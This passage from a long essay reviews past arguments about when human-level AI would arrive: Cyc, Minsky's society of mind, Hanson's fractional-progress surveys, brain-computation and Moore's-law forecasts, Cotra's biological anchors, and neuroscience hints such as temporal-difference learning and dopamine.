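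The comparison is reasonable for a mind that engineers design by hand, where one change can break ten other things. It is weaker for a program, because engineers can copy and test a program thousands of times but can't keep rebuilding New York to compare street plans.

### Cyc and the shortage of knowledge

Lenat had built EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that applied its rules of thumb to those same rules in order to improve them. The experience led him to think that researchers overrated clever designs, and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that large programs had long been limited by their fragility, which Horvitz also complained of, and by the huge amount of labor it took to build them.

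Lenat's plan for Cyc had two stages. People would first enter everyday knowledge by hand. Once the program had enough knowledge to read, ask questions and understand the answers, it would learn the rest by itself. The plan implied a long period of slow progress followed by much faster progress. Lenat (1995) thought Cyc was approaching this transition, and had "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years.

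An entry in Cyc links things by a named relation, as "works as" links "Bob" to "engineer," and a separate inference engine combines entries into proofs. Lenat found that everyday facts are true only by default and that some are wrong in a setting such as heart surgery, so each entry had to be tied to the contexts in which it held. The designers of default logic had the same problem with exceptions. The collection kept growing, and according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Cyc's owners now claim 25 million entries.

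But Cyc did not start learning from ordinary text on Lenat's schedule. In 2006 he gave a talk to current and former AI researchers, which he wrote up two years later as *The Voice of the Turtle*. In it, he complains briefly about the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and then lists ten factors that had delayed "a true strong AI."

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was hopeless. To show why, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. In Cyc, "Paris is the capital of France" would become something like "G1 G2 G3." He thought the original statement had never given the program any more information than that, and that the English words only made it look like knowledge to people.

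Hanson objected that a person would fail the test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if a new meaningless symbol replaced every word they heard or spoke. A commenter on Hanson's post added that a large enough collection of entries may limit what its symbols can mean. If a database records only that G1 is on G2, G1 could be a cat or a dog. If it also records the shape of G1's pupils and what pupils and eyes are, G1 can't be a dog. This is a fair answer to the claim that Cyc's entries meant nothing, but it doesn't show that Cyc could do much with them. Yudkowsky also complained that Cyc could not perceive, act or reason with probabilities.

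Hanson's defense of Cyc led to a testable prediction. If knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close in size and scope. These projects didn't import it, and by 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might contain too little information or have it in the wrong format. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky won this dispute.

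The result counts more against Lenat's method than against his belief that programs needed more knowledge. According to the same review, developers trained GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and similar programs on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Such programs depend heavily on human knowledge, as Lenat expected, but they got it from ordinary text, without the hand-entered primer that was supposed to come first.

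### Minsky's society of mind

Lenat expected the mind to need many facts, and Minsky expected it to need many methods. In 2007 *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, listed both men among the symbolists, who try to model human reasoning directly. Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he calls agents, none of them intelligent alone.

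One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder uses others to choose a place, add blocks and decide when the tower is finished. The agent that adds blocks depends on agents that find a block, get it and put it on top, and getting a block depends on agents for grasping and moving. Builder only switches on other agents, and the skill comes from how they are connected.

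Minsky also thought that children often make progress by learning to manage abilities they already have. A young child who sees water poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one usually says there is now more water. In Minsky's explanation, the child has one agent that compares heights, another that compares widths, and perhaps another that remembers that nobody added water. The child needs a new agent to settle the conflict between them, and more practice at judging heights won't provide it.

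If Minsky was right, researchers had failed to find the master principle of intelligence because there wasn't one. His theory also explains why adding more rules to a program might not make it more general, since the rules need something to manage them. But even if a mind has many parts, engineers may not have to invent each one. A simple learning process might produce thousands of specialized agents, much as Bostrom hoped that two or three learning rules could account for most of what the brain does. Minsky also didn't estimate how many agents engineers would have to invent, so we can't use his theory to predict how long the work would take.

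### How to get two to four centuries

Hanson, who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences true, and 8% true of something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem.

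If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. That is 400 years for 5% and 200 years for 10%, including the twenty already past. The post says only that there is probably at least a century to go, and "maybe a great many centuries."

The answer changes a lot if the pace rises. Suppose progress grows by a fixed factor in each twenty-year period. The table shows how many years would remain, counting from 2012.

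| Pace of progress | Years left if 5% is done | Years left if 10% is done |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 380 | 180 |
| Grows by half every 20 years | 98 | 68 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |

The people Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed no acceleration, but they could easily have missed it. If the pace doubles every twenty years and a field covers 5% in that time, it covers about 2.1% in the first decade and 2.9% in the second. Someone looking back over a career would probably not notice the difference, but if the acceleration continues, the remaining 95% takes 68 years instead of 380.

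Misjudging *f* matters just as much, because *f* is small and we are dividing by it. A field that has covered 2% of the distance needs 1,000 years in total, while one that has covered 20% needs 100. Researchers would have to tell these cases apart without ever having seen the endpoint.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human ability. Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for programs that can explain themselves to people, and at that rate reaching human ability would take more than 4,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as scheduling, had passed human ability twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it at the start of the period, so that nobody could pick only the parts that had done well. That was a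 sensible precaution, but his sample was still about fifteen people he happened to meet.

Some of the later answers also differed from the first ones on whether progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group kept updating, lists four people who saw progress speeding up. Hanson asked all four in 2014 or later, and three of them said the speed-up had begun only in the last few years.

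A larger survey gave much shorter times. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's method to his experts' answers and to 107 usable answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The answers from Hanson's experts implied a wait of 372 years from 2020, while those from the 2016 survey implied 36 years. Of the researchers surveyed in 2016, 67% thought that progress was accelerating.

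Part of the difference came from experience. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. The veterans may have had a more realistic idea of how hard the problems were, or they may have been averaging over slow early decades that the newcomers never saw. In the second case, the newcomers' answers would better reflect the current pace. AI Impacts leaves both explanations open.

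Yudkowsky objected to this kind of forecast four years before Hanson published his. He argued that Schank couldn't know the shortest time in which someone could build AGI without knowing the best way to build it. AI looks very hard to people who don't know how to build it, but that impression comes from their ignorance and doesn't show how far away AI is. The less they know, the wider their range of dates should be, both earlier and later. The spread in Hanson's answers supports him. It is a good reason to put some probability on AGI within a few decades and some on a wait of centuries, though it doesn't show that the early dates are more likely.

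He also denied that each step toward human-level intelligence must take exponentially more computing power or programming effort. Evolution had no foresight and no growing supply of resources, yet the brains of human ancestors became about five times larger in around five million years, and their abilities increased by much more. If each step had been exponentially harder than the last, the process should have stalled. Hanson thought that growth in human history came mainly from many small improvements, which people passed on through culture. Both could be right, since evolution may have needed only a modest number of changes to produce the human brain, while people with such brains needed tens of thousands of years to learn what they could do with them.

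The steady pace in Hanson's estimate requires growing effort. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. The researchers were therefore reporting what they had achieved with a thousandfold improvement in their machines. Another 180 years on the same terms would require a further improvement by a factor of about 10^27, and another 380 years a factor of about 10^57, which is physically impossible. This looks much like the exponential requirement that Yudkowsky thought evolution had ruled out.

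Hanson believed that faster computers had contributed a lot, so he could not avoid this problem by saying that researchers would have collected their small innovations at the same rate without them. In a passage cited in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously." If so, a forecaster needed to know the price of computers as well as the number of innovations still to come.

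## The case from faster hardware

The argument from faster hardware begins with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. Its supporters then project the growth of computer speed to find the year when computers will match the brain. Finally, they need a reason to expect capable programs once researchers can afford such machines. Most critics attacked this last step, though most of the arithmetic went into estimating the year.

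### How fast is a brain?

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

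This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and that programmers could imitate all of it as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls getting 10^12 in the 1970s by comparing switching in brains with switching in circuits, and 10^13 in the mid-1980s by scaling up the retina by number of neurons. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, which raised the estimate another tenfold. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the older method would have given only 10^12.

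Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second were equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, Kasparov's brain would have played chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency. Moravec found that plausible, but he had no independent estimate of the fraction. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, the fraction is one in 30,000, which isn't obviously absurd either.

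Counting synapses gives higher figures. If the brain has 10^15 synapses that each carry ten signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the total is 10^16 operations a second. Bostrom assumed 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the noise. Ray Kurzweil, a well-known futurist who argues from faster hardware, used 2 × 10^16, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021).

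Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the question in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he concluded that the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. One of his reasons was an estimate of 10^15, based on the number of synapses and an assumed rate of only about one signal per second. Two decades of further neuroscience had not narrowed the range, and Moravec's and Bostrom's figures still fit inside it.

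### From operations to dates

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg put a PC with two high-end graphics cards at about 10^13 FLOPS in 2009. Reaching 10^16 takes a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At 18 months each, that is 15 years, so a PC with two high-end cards should have reached 10^16 FLOPS in 2024. The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the estimate of the brain's computing power.

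| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
| 10^15 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 10^16 | 2019 | 2024 | 2029 |
| 10^17 | 2022 | 2029 | 2036 |

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date when computers match it by only five years. This made such dates look much firmer than Hanson's estimates, where halving the estimated fraction of progress so far doubles the total time. But the error stays this small only if the exponential growth continues.

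Engineers had often predicted that chips would stop shrinking. Moravec recalls that many published such warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometers, and that similar warnings appeared in 1996, at around 0.1 micrometers. In 2009 the research firm iSuppli, which Wood cites, forecast that Moore's law would stop driving chip production after 2014 because the equipment for making smaller chips would never earn back its cost. Moravec thought the industry would keep finding solutions as long as doing so was profitable enough. He noted that the solutions needed in the 1970s had already been in research labs for years when production engineers published their warnings.

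Forecasts of supercomputer speed were fairly accurate. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected a machine with 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008, but Moravec reported in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed that speed. Legg expected a supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOPS by 2020. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first to pass that mark on LINPACK, the standard speed test that Legg used.

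Forecasts for cheap computers had mixed results. In January 2025 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that does about 10^14 operations per second in the 32-bit arithmetic Legg was counting. It cost $1,999 at launch, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 | Bostrom | Passed by October 2005 |
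| Supercomputer with 10^17 between 2015 and 2024 | Bostrom | Passed by 2022 |
| Supercomputer with 10^18 by 2020 | Legg | Passed in May 2022 |
| Home computer with 10^14 before 2030 | Moravec | Possible with one graphics card in 2025 |
| $1,000 computer with 2 × 10^16 in 2023 | Kurzweil | About $380,000 of graphics cards in 2025 |

Two of the 2025 cards do about 2 × 10^14 operations per second, so the extrapolation from Legg's PC was too high by a factor of about 50. Speed had doubled about every three and a half years instead of every 18 months. The cards are several times faster in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, but this doesn't make up the factor of 50. Supercomputers came closer to doubling in speed every 18 months, partly because their builders could buy more chips.

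At launch prices, enough of these cards to perform 10^16 32-bit operations per second would cost about $190,000. The price looks lower if the hardware is rented. According to *Biological Anchors*, $1 bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so an hour at 10^16 per second cost $360. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expected the price to halve every two and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the same blog, calls her forecast "pretty close". At her rate, the hour costs about $70 in 2026, or 70 cents at Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. Moravec had argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. At his estimate, the hardware alone now meets that condition.

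### What researchers could do with the speed

Moravec's evidence that speed matters came from robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex gray patches, as smart bombs did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He estimated that finding objects in clutter in real time would take about 10,000 MIPS, since existing programs needed about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS.

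Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. The first good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Moravec expected learning to become more important as computers got faster, because programmers can't tune programs with many adjustable numbers by hand. If he was right, faster hardware allows programmers to replace many hacks with learning.

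Moravec argued that this hadn't happened sooner because AI researchers had used gains in computing power to get cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but researchers went from sharing computers that cost millions of dollars to having their own for about $10,000, at about the same speed. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs went from terrible to world champion in forty years. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could examine. This is decent evidence that a lack of computing power slows a field down. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because looking through more moves helps in chess more directly than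 it helps in, say, understanding a story.

Legg thought that the algorithms were the main problem, but that computing power would still matter for two reasons. Faster computers help researchers find the right algorithms, and they make less efficient algorithms usable. He mentioned a paper in which graphics cards made learning about 100 times faster for large deep belief networks, a kind of neural network. At that speed, an experiment that used to take 100 days takes one. A researcher who could try three or four designs a year can try hundreds, including some that would have been too risky to spend three months on.

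The benefit of faster hardware depends on how researchers search for programs. If they try every possible program in order of length, each additional bit doubles the number of programs, so a computer 1,000 times faster lets them search programs only ten bits longer. They gain much more if they can tell which designs are getting better and build on those. The benefit also depends on how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. A thousandfold speed-up makes up for an algorithm that wastes 999 of every 1,000 operations. But if the running time doubles with each item added to the problem, the faster machine can handle only ten more items. Wood observes that better hardware only delays the point at which algorithms that scale badly fail.

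At the extreme, researchers with almost no insight could try to rerun evolution. Cotra's 2020 report on AI forecasts, which *Biological Anchors* summarizes, estimates how many operations this would take. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. About 10^20 of them were alive at any time, and the average animal's nervous system performed about 10^5 operations per second, since nearly all were tiny worms. Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the figure at 10^45, and Yudkowsky recalls a calculation from around 2006 that gave roughly 10^43.

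At 2020 prices, 10^41 operations would cost $10^24. Reducing that to $1 billion would take about 50 halvings of the price, which is 75 years at 18 months each or 125 years at two and a half years each. Needing 10^45 operations would add another 20 to 33 years. These estimates cover only the animals' brains, not the world they lived in. Since Bostrom did not trust Moore's law more than about fifteen years ahead, the evolution estimate gives at best a very loose upper bound on when general intelligence will arrive.

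Hsu (2008), in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, saw such estimates as a reason for pessimism. Drawing on a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum, he complained that most forecasts counted the computing needed to simulate a brain but not the computing needed to evolve one. A newborn's brain already contains the results of a very long evolutionary search, which a computer of the same speed lacks. This is a serious gap in the argument from parity, though researchers could search more cleverly than evolution did, or copy some of its results.

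### Were computers already fast enough?

McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, thought speed wasn't the obstacle. Wood reports that Minsky agreed and thought the computers commonly found in universities and companies were already powerful enough for human-level AI. In a 2007 book, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall explained Minsky's intuition by comparing birds with airplanes. A bird is full of muscles, bones, feathers and nerves, but an airplane can fly with far fewer moving parts. An artificial mind might likewise be much simpler than a brain.

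Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* that this could be plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing." Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, and programs that interpret such data must weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses. By his retina estimate, a 1-MIPS computer of the 1970s would need about 17 minutes just to find the edges and movements in one second of vision.

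That is a strong reply if an intelligent machine has to see in real time. But people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so general intelligence does not require fast vision. Slow computers were less of a problem for McCarthy's plan of reasoning with facts written in logic than for plans like Bostrom's, in which a network learns about the world through cameras and microphones.

If McCarthy and Minsky were right, hardware did not limit how early general intelligence could arrive, and matching the brain's computing power would change little. Faster hardware could still affect what happened after someone found the missing ideas. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* considers the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI arrives when the computing power to run a human mind is already "cheap and plentiful." In that case, general intelligence could arrive very suddenly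 after a long wait for ideas.

Some people objected more radically that no amount of speed would help. They doubted that anyone in 2008 would have known how to build AGI even with a computer that had unlimited memory and finished any computation instantly. A table of responses to every situation would have required more data than anyone had, and a theorem-proving program would have needed a formal description of the world, which nobody knew how to write.

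The objection is not quite right about such a machine, because its owner could run every program up to some enormous length and keep the shortest ones that passed a set of tests. Writing good tests would be hard, but much easier than designing a mind. The objection is stronger for real computers, because this search would be hopelessly slow on them and their owners would need some idea of where to look.

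The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that software was not improving the way hardware was, and that large programs became brittle as they grew more complex. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that required three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By the time of his reply, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. He also reported that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier.

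From this experience, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year. These figures support much of Lanier's point. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times as productive and computers a billion times as powerful. If people had to write a mind line by line, the hardware would be ready long before the software.

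Kurzweil had a better answer to the complaint about brittleness. He agreed that powerful enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and proposed to get the rest from studying the brain and from self-organizing methods such as neural networks. With these methods, a programmer does not have to write out all the complexity of the finished program. But the hardware argument then depends on learning methods that work at large scale, which Moore's law could not guarantee.

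In Geordie Rose's factoring comparison, the old Apple II running the new algorithm was about three times as fast as the new supercomputer running the old algorithm. The supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by 2005, and the Apple II could do at most about a million. The new algorithm therefore sped up the job by a factor of about 800 million or more, roughly three times the speed-up from the new hardware. With both, the job would take less than half a second.

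Yudkowsky concluded that for any AI problem that was not very easy, he would much rather have modern theory and an Apple II than 1970s theory and a Blue Gene. In practice, researchers got both better theory and faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* reports that the record for the largest number factored rose by about six digits a year from 1988 to 2009. The hardware used to set those records grew ten-thousandfold, and AI Impacts could not tell how much of the progress came from it. Separating the effects of theory and hardware will be much harder for intelligence than for factoring, where everyone agrees on the problem and the measure of success.

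### Yudkowsky's case against forecasts from biology

Cotra's report addressed the gap Hsu had complained about by distinguishing the computing needed to *run* a human-level AI from the computing needed to *train* it. She assumed that running one would take about 10^16 operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, to allow for engineers being less efficient than evolution. Training would take far more computing. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, it would need about 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations in total. Her estimates for training a neural network of that size with known methods ran from 10^30 to 10^36 operations, depending on how long it takes to find out whether an action worked. A machine running at 10^16 operations per second would need about three million years to perform 10^30.

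She weighted each estimate, along with the one for evolution, and projected prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. This gave a 50% chance by 2052 of AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Yudkowsky thought that this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
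- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge

The computing power that AGI requires should fall as people learn more, and the computing power available should rise, so at some point there should be enough. But we can't calculate when. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but nobody knows how to graph knowledge, and the relation between knowledge and computing needs is almost completely unknown.

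Yudkowsky compared predicting AGI from operation counts to predicting it from power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he expected the same of computation. For example, most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to perform huge numbers of operations at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. He was therefore confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind that used fewer operations than a brain.

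The essay is mostly a dialogue with imaginary opponents. Its imaginary Moravec, speaking in 1988, argues that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution needed should soon be able to build intelligence too. Yudkowsky answers that if this were true, the supercomputers of the time should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. The real Moravec's explanation was that supercomputers were too expensive to waste on imitating animals, and the computers robot builders could get were much slower. If so, the price of computing matters more than the speed of the fastest computers, but his explanation doesn't supply the other two quantities.

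Yudkowsky also doubted Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years. He estimated that fifteen years of such progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 50. This implied that researchers with the methods of 2006 could have reproduced any result of 2021 by using 50 times the computing, which he found unbelievable.

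Defenders of such forecasts replied that the biological figures were useful mainly as rough limits. If a graduate student could afford to rerun all of evolution, people who had no idea when AGI would arrive should expect it sooner, even though nobody would build it that way. AI researchers also borrow from the brain, so what evolution found is somewhat relevant to their search. But a limit as high as 10^41 operations does little to help forecasters choose between 2030 and 2060 as the arrival date.

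*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that by 2026 each side had been partly right. Although Yudkowsky had expected new kinds of methods to make the calculation obsolete, progress still came largely from bigger data centers and more efficient versions of known methods. But Cotra's date now looked much too late. She had expected the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it had grown 10.7-fold.

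The forecast has to cross roughly twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, fifteen years of progress would make them about 14 million times as efficient, which makes Yudkowsky's disbelief at a factor of 50 look reasonable. Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, and she wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

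## The case from neuroscience as a source of designs

Bostrom and Kurzweil counted on brain research to supply much of the software for fast computers. Legg made a more modest proposal in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought engineers could learn from neuroscience which mechanisms belong in a working design, and so have fewer designs to search.

### Hints for designers

Legg thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design." It represents what an animal perceives and does at several timescales, and it has separate machinery for precisely timed movements. Underneath these is a system for *reinforcement learning*, learning by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He answered that it can be an important part of a design that works, because the brain uses it.

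Another of his examples was that the brain seems to have two ways of choosing actions, which researchers call *model-free* and *model-based*. A commuter who takes the usual road out of habit is making a model-free choice, while one who hears that the bridge is closed and works out a new route is making a model-based choice, because this takes some internal model of the roads. He also gave the example of internal rewards, which the brain seems to produce when an animal finds useful information, before that information has led to food.

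Legg wrote in the comments under his post that as such hints accumulate, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially." Suppose designing a mind comes down to 100 yes-or-no choices, which allows about 10^30 designs. Each hint that settles one choice halves the number of possible designs. Ten hints reduce it by a factor of about 1,000, which helps researchers who try designs blindly as much as a computer 1,000 times faster would. But thirty hints would still leave about 10^21 designs, so the researchers would also need a good way to search them.

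Real hints are vaguer than this. Knowing that the brain uses reinforcement learning doesn't settle which kind it uses, and Legg reported evidence for three different algorithms. One reader replied that he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers without finding anything distinctly relevant to AGI. Some of the brain's mechanisms may exist only because neurons are slow or because animals have to find food. An engineer who treats these mechanisms as requirements could rule out simpler designs that would also work.

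### Learning from errors in prediction

Legg's main example was *temporal-difference learning*, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. A program that uses it keeps a running prediction, for each situation or *state*, of how much reward will follow. It doesn't wait for the final outcome to correct a prediction. It makes a correction at every step, using the *temporal-difference error*:

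δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the predicted value of the current state, *V*(*s*′) is the predicted value of the next state, and *r* is the reward received between them. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program adds a fraction of δ to *V*(*s*), so the prediction rises when δ is positive, meaning things have gone better than predicted, and falls when δ is negative.

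Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment, and gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, each correction be half the error, and all the predictions start at zero. On the first trial, the error is zero until the juice arrives, when it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The predicted value of the wait therefore rises to 0.5.

On the second trial, the error is still zero when the light comes on, because the monkey has not yet learned that the light predicts juice. When the wait begins, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the light rises to 0.225. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of the wait rises to 0.75.

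The table shows the errors as training continues, assuming that the light comes on at unpredictable times. The value of the state before the light therefore stays at zero.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
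| After long training, with no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves earlier, from the juice to the light, which is the first sign that juice is coming. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described the same pattern in the brains of monkeys. Schultz had recorded the activity of single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and movement. Unexpected juice made these neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. When no juice came, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. This drop is the most impressive result because nothing happened to the monkey at that moment.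 It makes sense only if the neurons were receiving a prediction of when the juice would come.

The dopamine recordings are about as good a hint as neuroscience gives, but engineers already had the algorithm. As *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) notes, reinforcement learning came from research on animal learning and conditioning, which is psychology more than brain science. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used temporal-difference learning to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. The recordings therefore gave AI researchers a reason to take one of their own methods more seriously. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, describes this as the usual order, with engineers solving a hard problem first and neuroscientists drawing on the solution afterward.

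In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in rats kept rising as the animals ran through a maze toward a familiar reward. This was hard to explain if dopamine tracks prediction error, because a fully predicted reward should produce no error on the way. In 2020 HyungGoo Kim and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on mice in virtual reality. When they suddenly moved a mouse closer to its goal, dopamine jumped, as expected if dopamine tracks the error and predicted value climbs steeply near the goal.

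Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard account more radically in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They proposed that animals learn backward, by looking for the likely cause of something important after it has happened, and that dopamine marks the events worth explaining. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew with experience, whereas the standard account implies that it should stay the same or shrink.

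Legg expected researchers to settle which algorithm the brain uses "in the next year or so," but they were still arguing about it more than a decade later. His general point still holds, since all sides agree that dopamine helps animals learn about rewards. But an engineer can't copy the brain's algorithm without knowing which one it is.

### The cortex

Legg thought the hardest problem was the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. More detailed wiring diagrams were coming, but he did not expect them to explain much by themselves. He suspected that neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be little help to AGI projects for at least five years. So even Legg expected the most important part of the design to come from engineers, and he guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would build networks that could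 fill the cortex's role.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, was more optimistic about the cortex. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he started from the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether a region handles sight, hearing or touch. Hawkins concluded that every region carries out the same basic procedure on different inputs. In experiments that supported him, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part developed many of the features of a visual region.

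Hawkins thought this procedure was remembering sequences and using them to predict what comes next. If someone moved the knob on your front door by an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you had never thought about where the knob was. In his theory, each region of the cortex constantly compares its predictions with the input from lower regions. When they match, the region passes up only a kind of name for the sequence, the way a song title stands for its notes. When they don't, it passes the surprising details to a higher region, which may have a broader pattern that explains them.

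If Hawkins was right, the cortex is more like Yudkowsky's rule for carrying than like a telephone directory. Legg called the book "a fun read" for newcomers but saw little in it that was original. A bigger weakness was that the theory did not describe the procedure in enough detail for anyone to write a program with the cortex's abilities. Hawkins founded Numenta to work out the details, but its programs never rivaled mainstream neural networks at tasks such as recognizing images. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, he still argues that researchers will have to imitate the cortex more closely to achieve AGI.

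Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next. Researchers were predicting the next letter or word from statistics long before Hawkins's book, so this method need not have come from his work.

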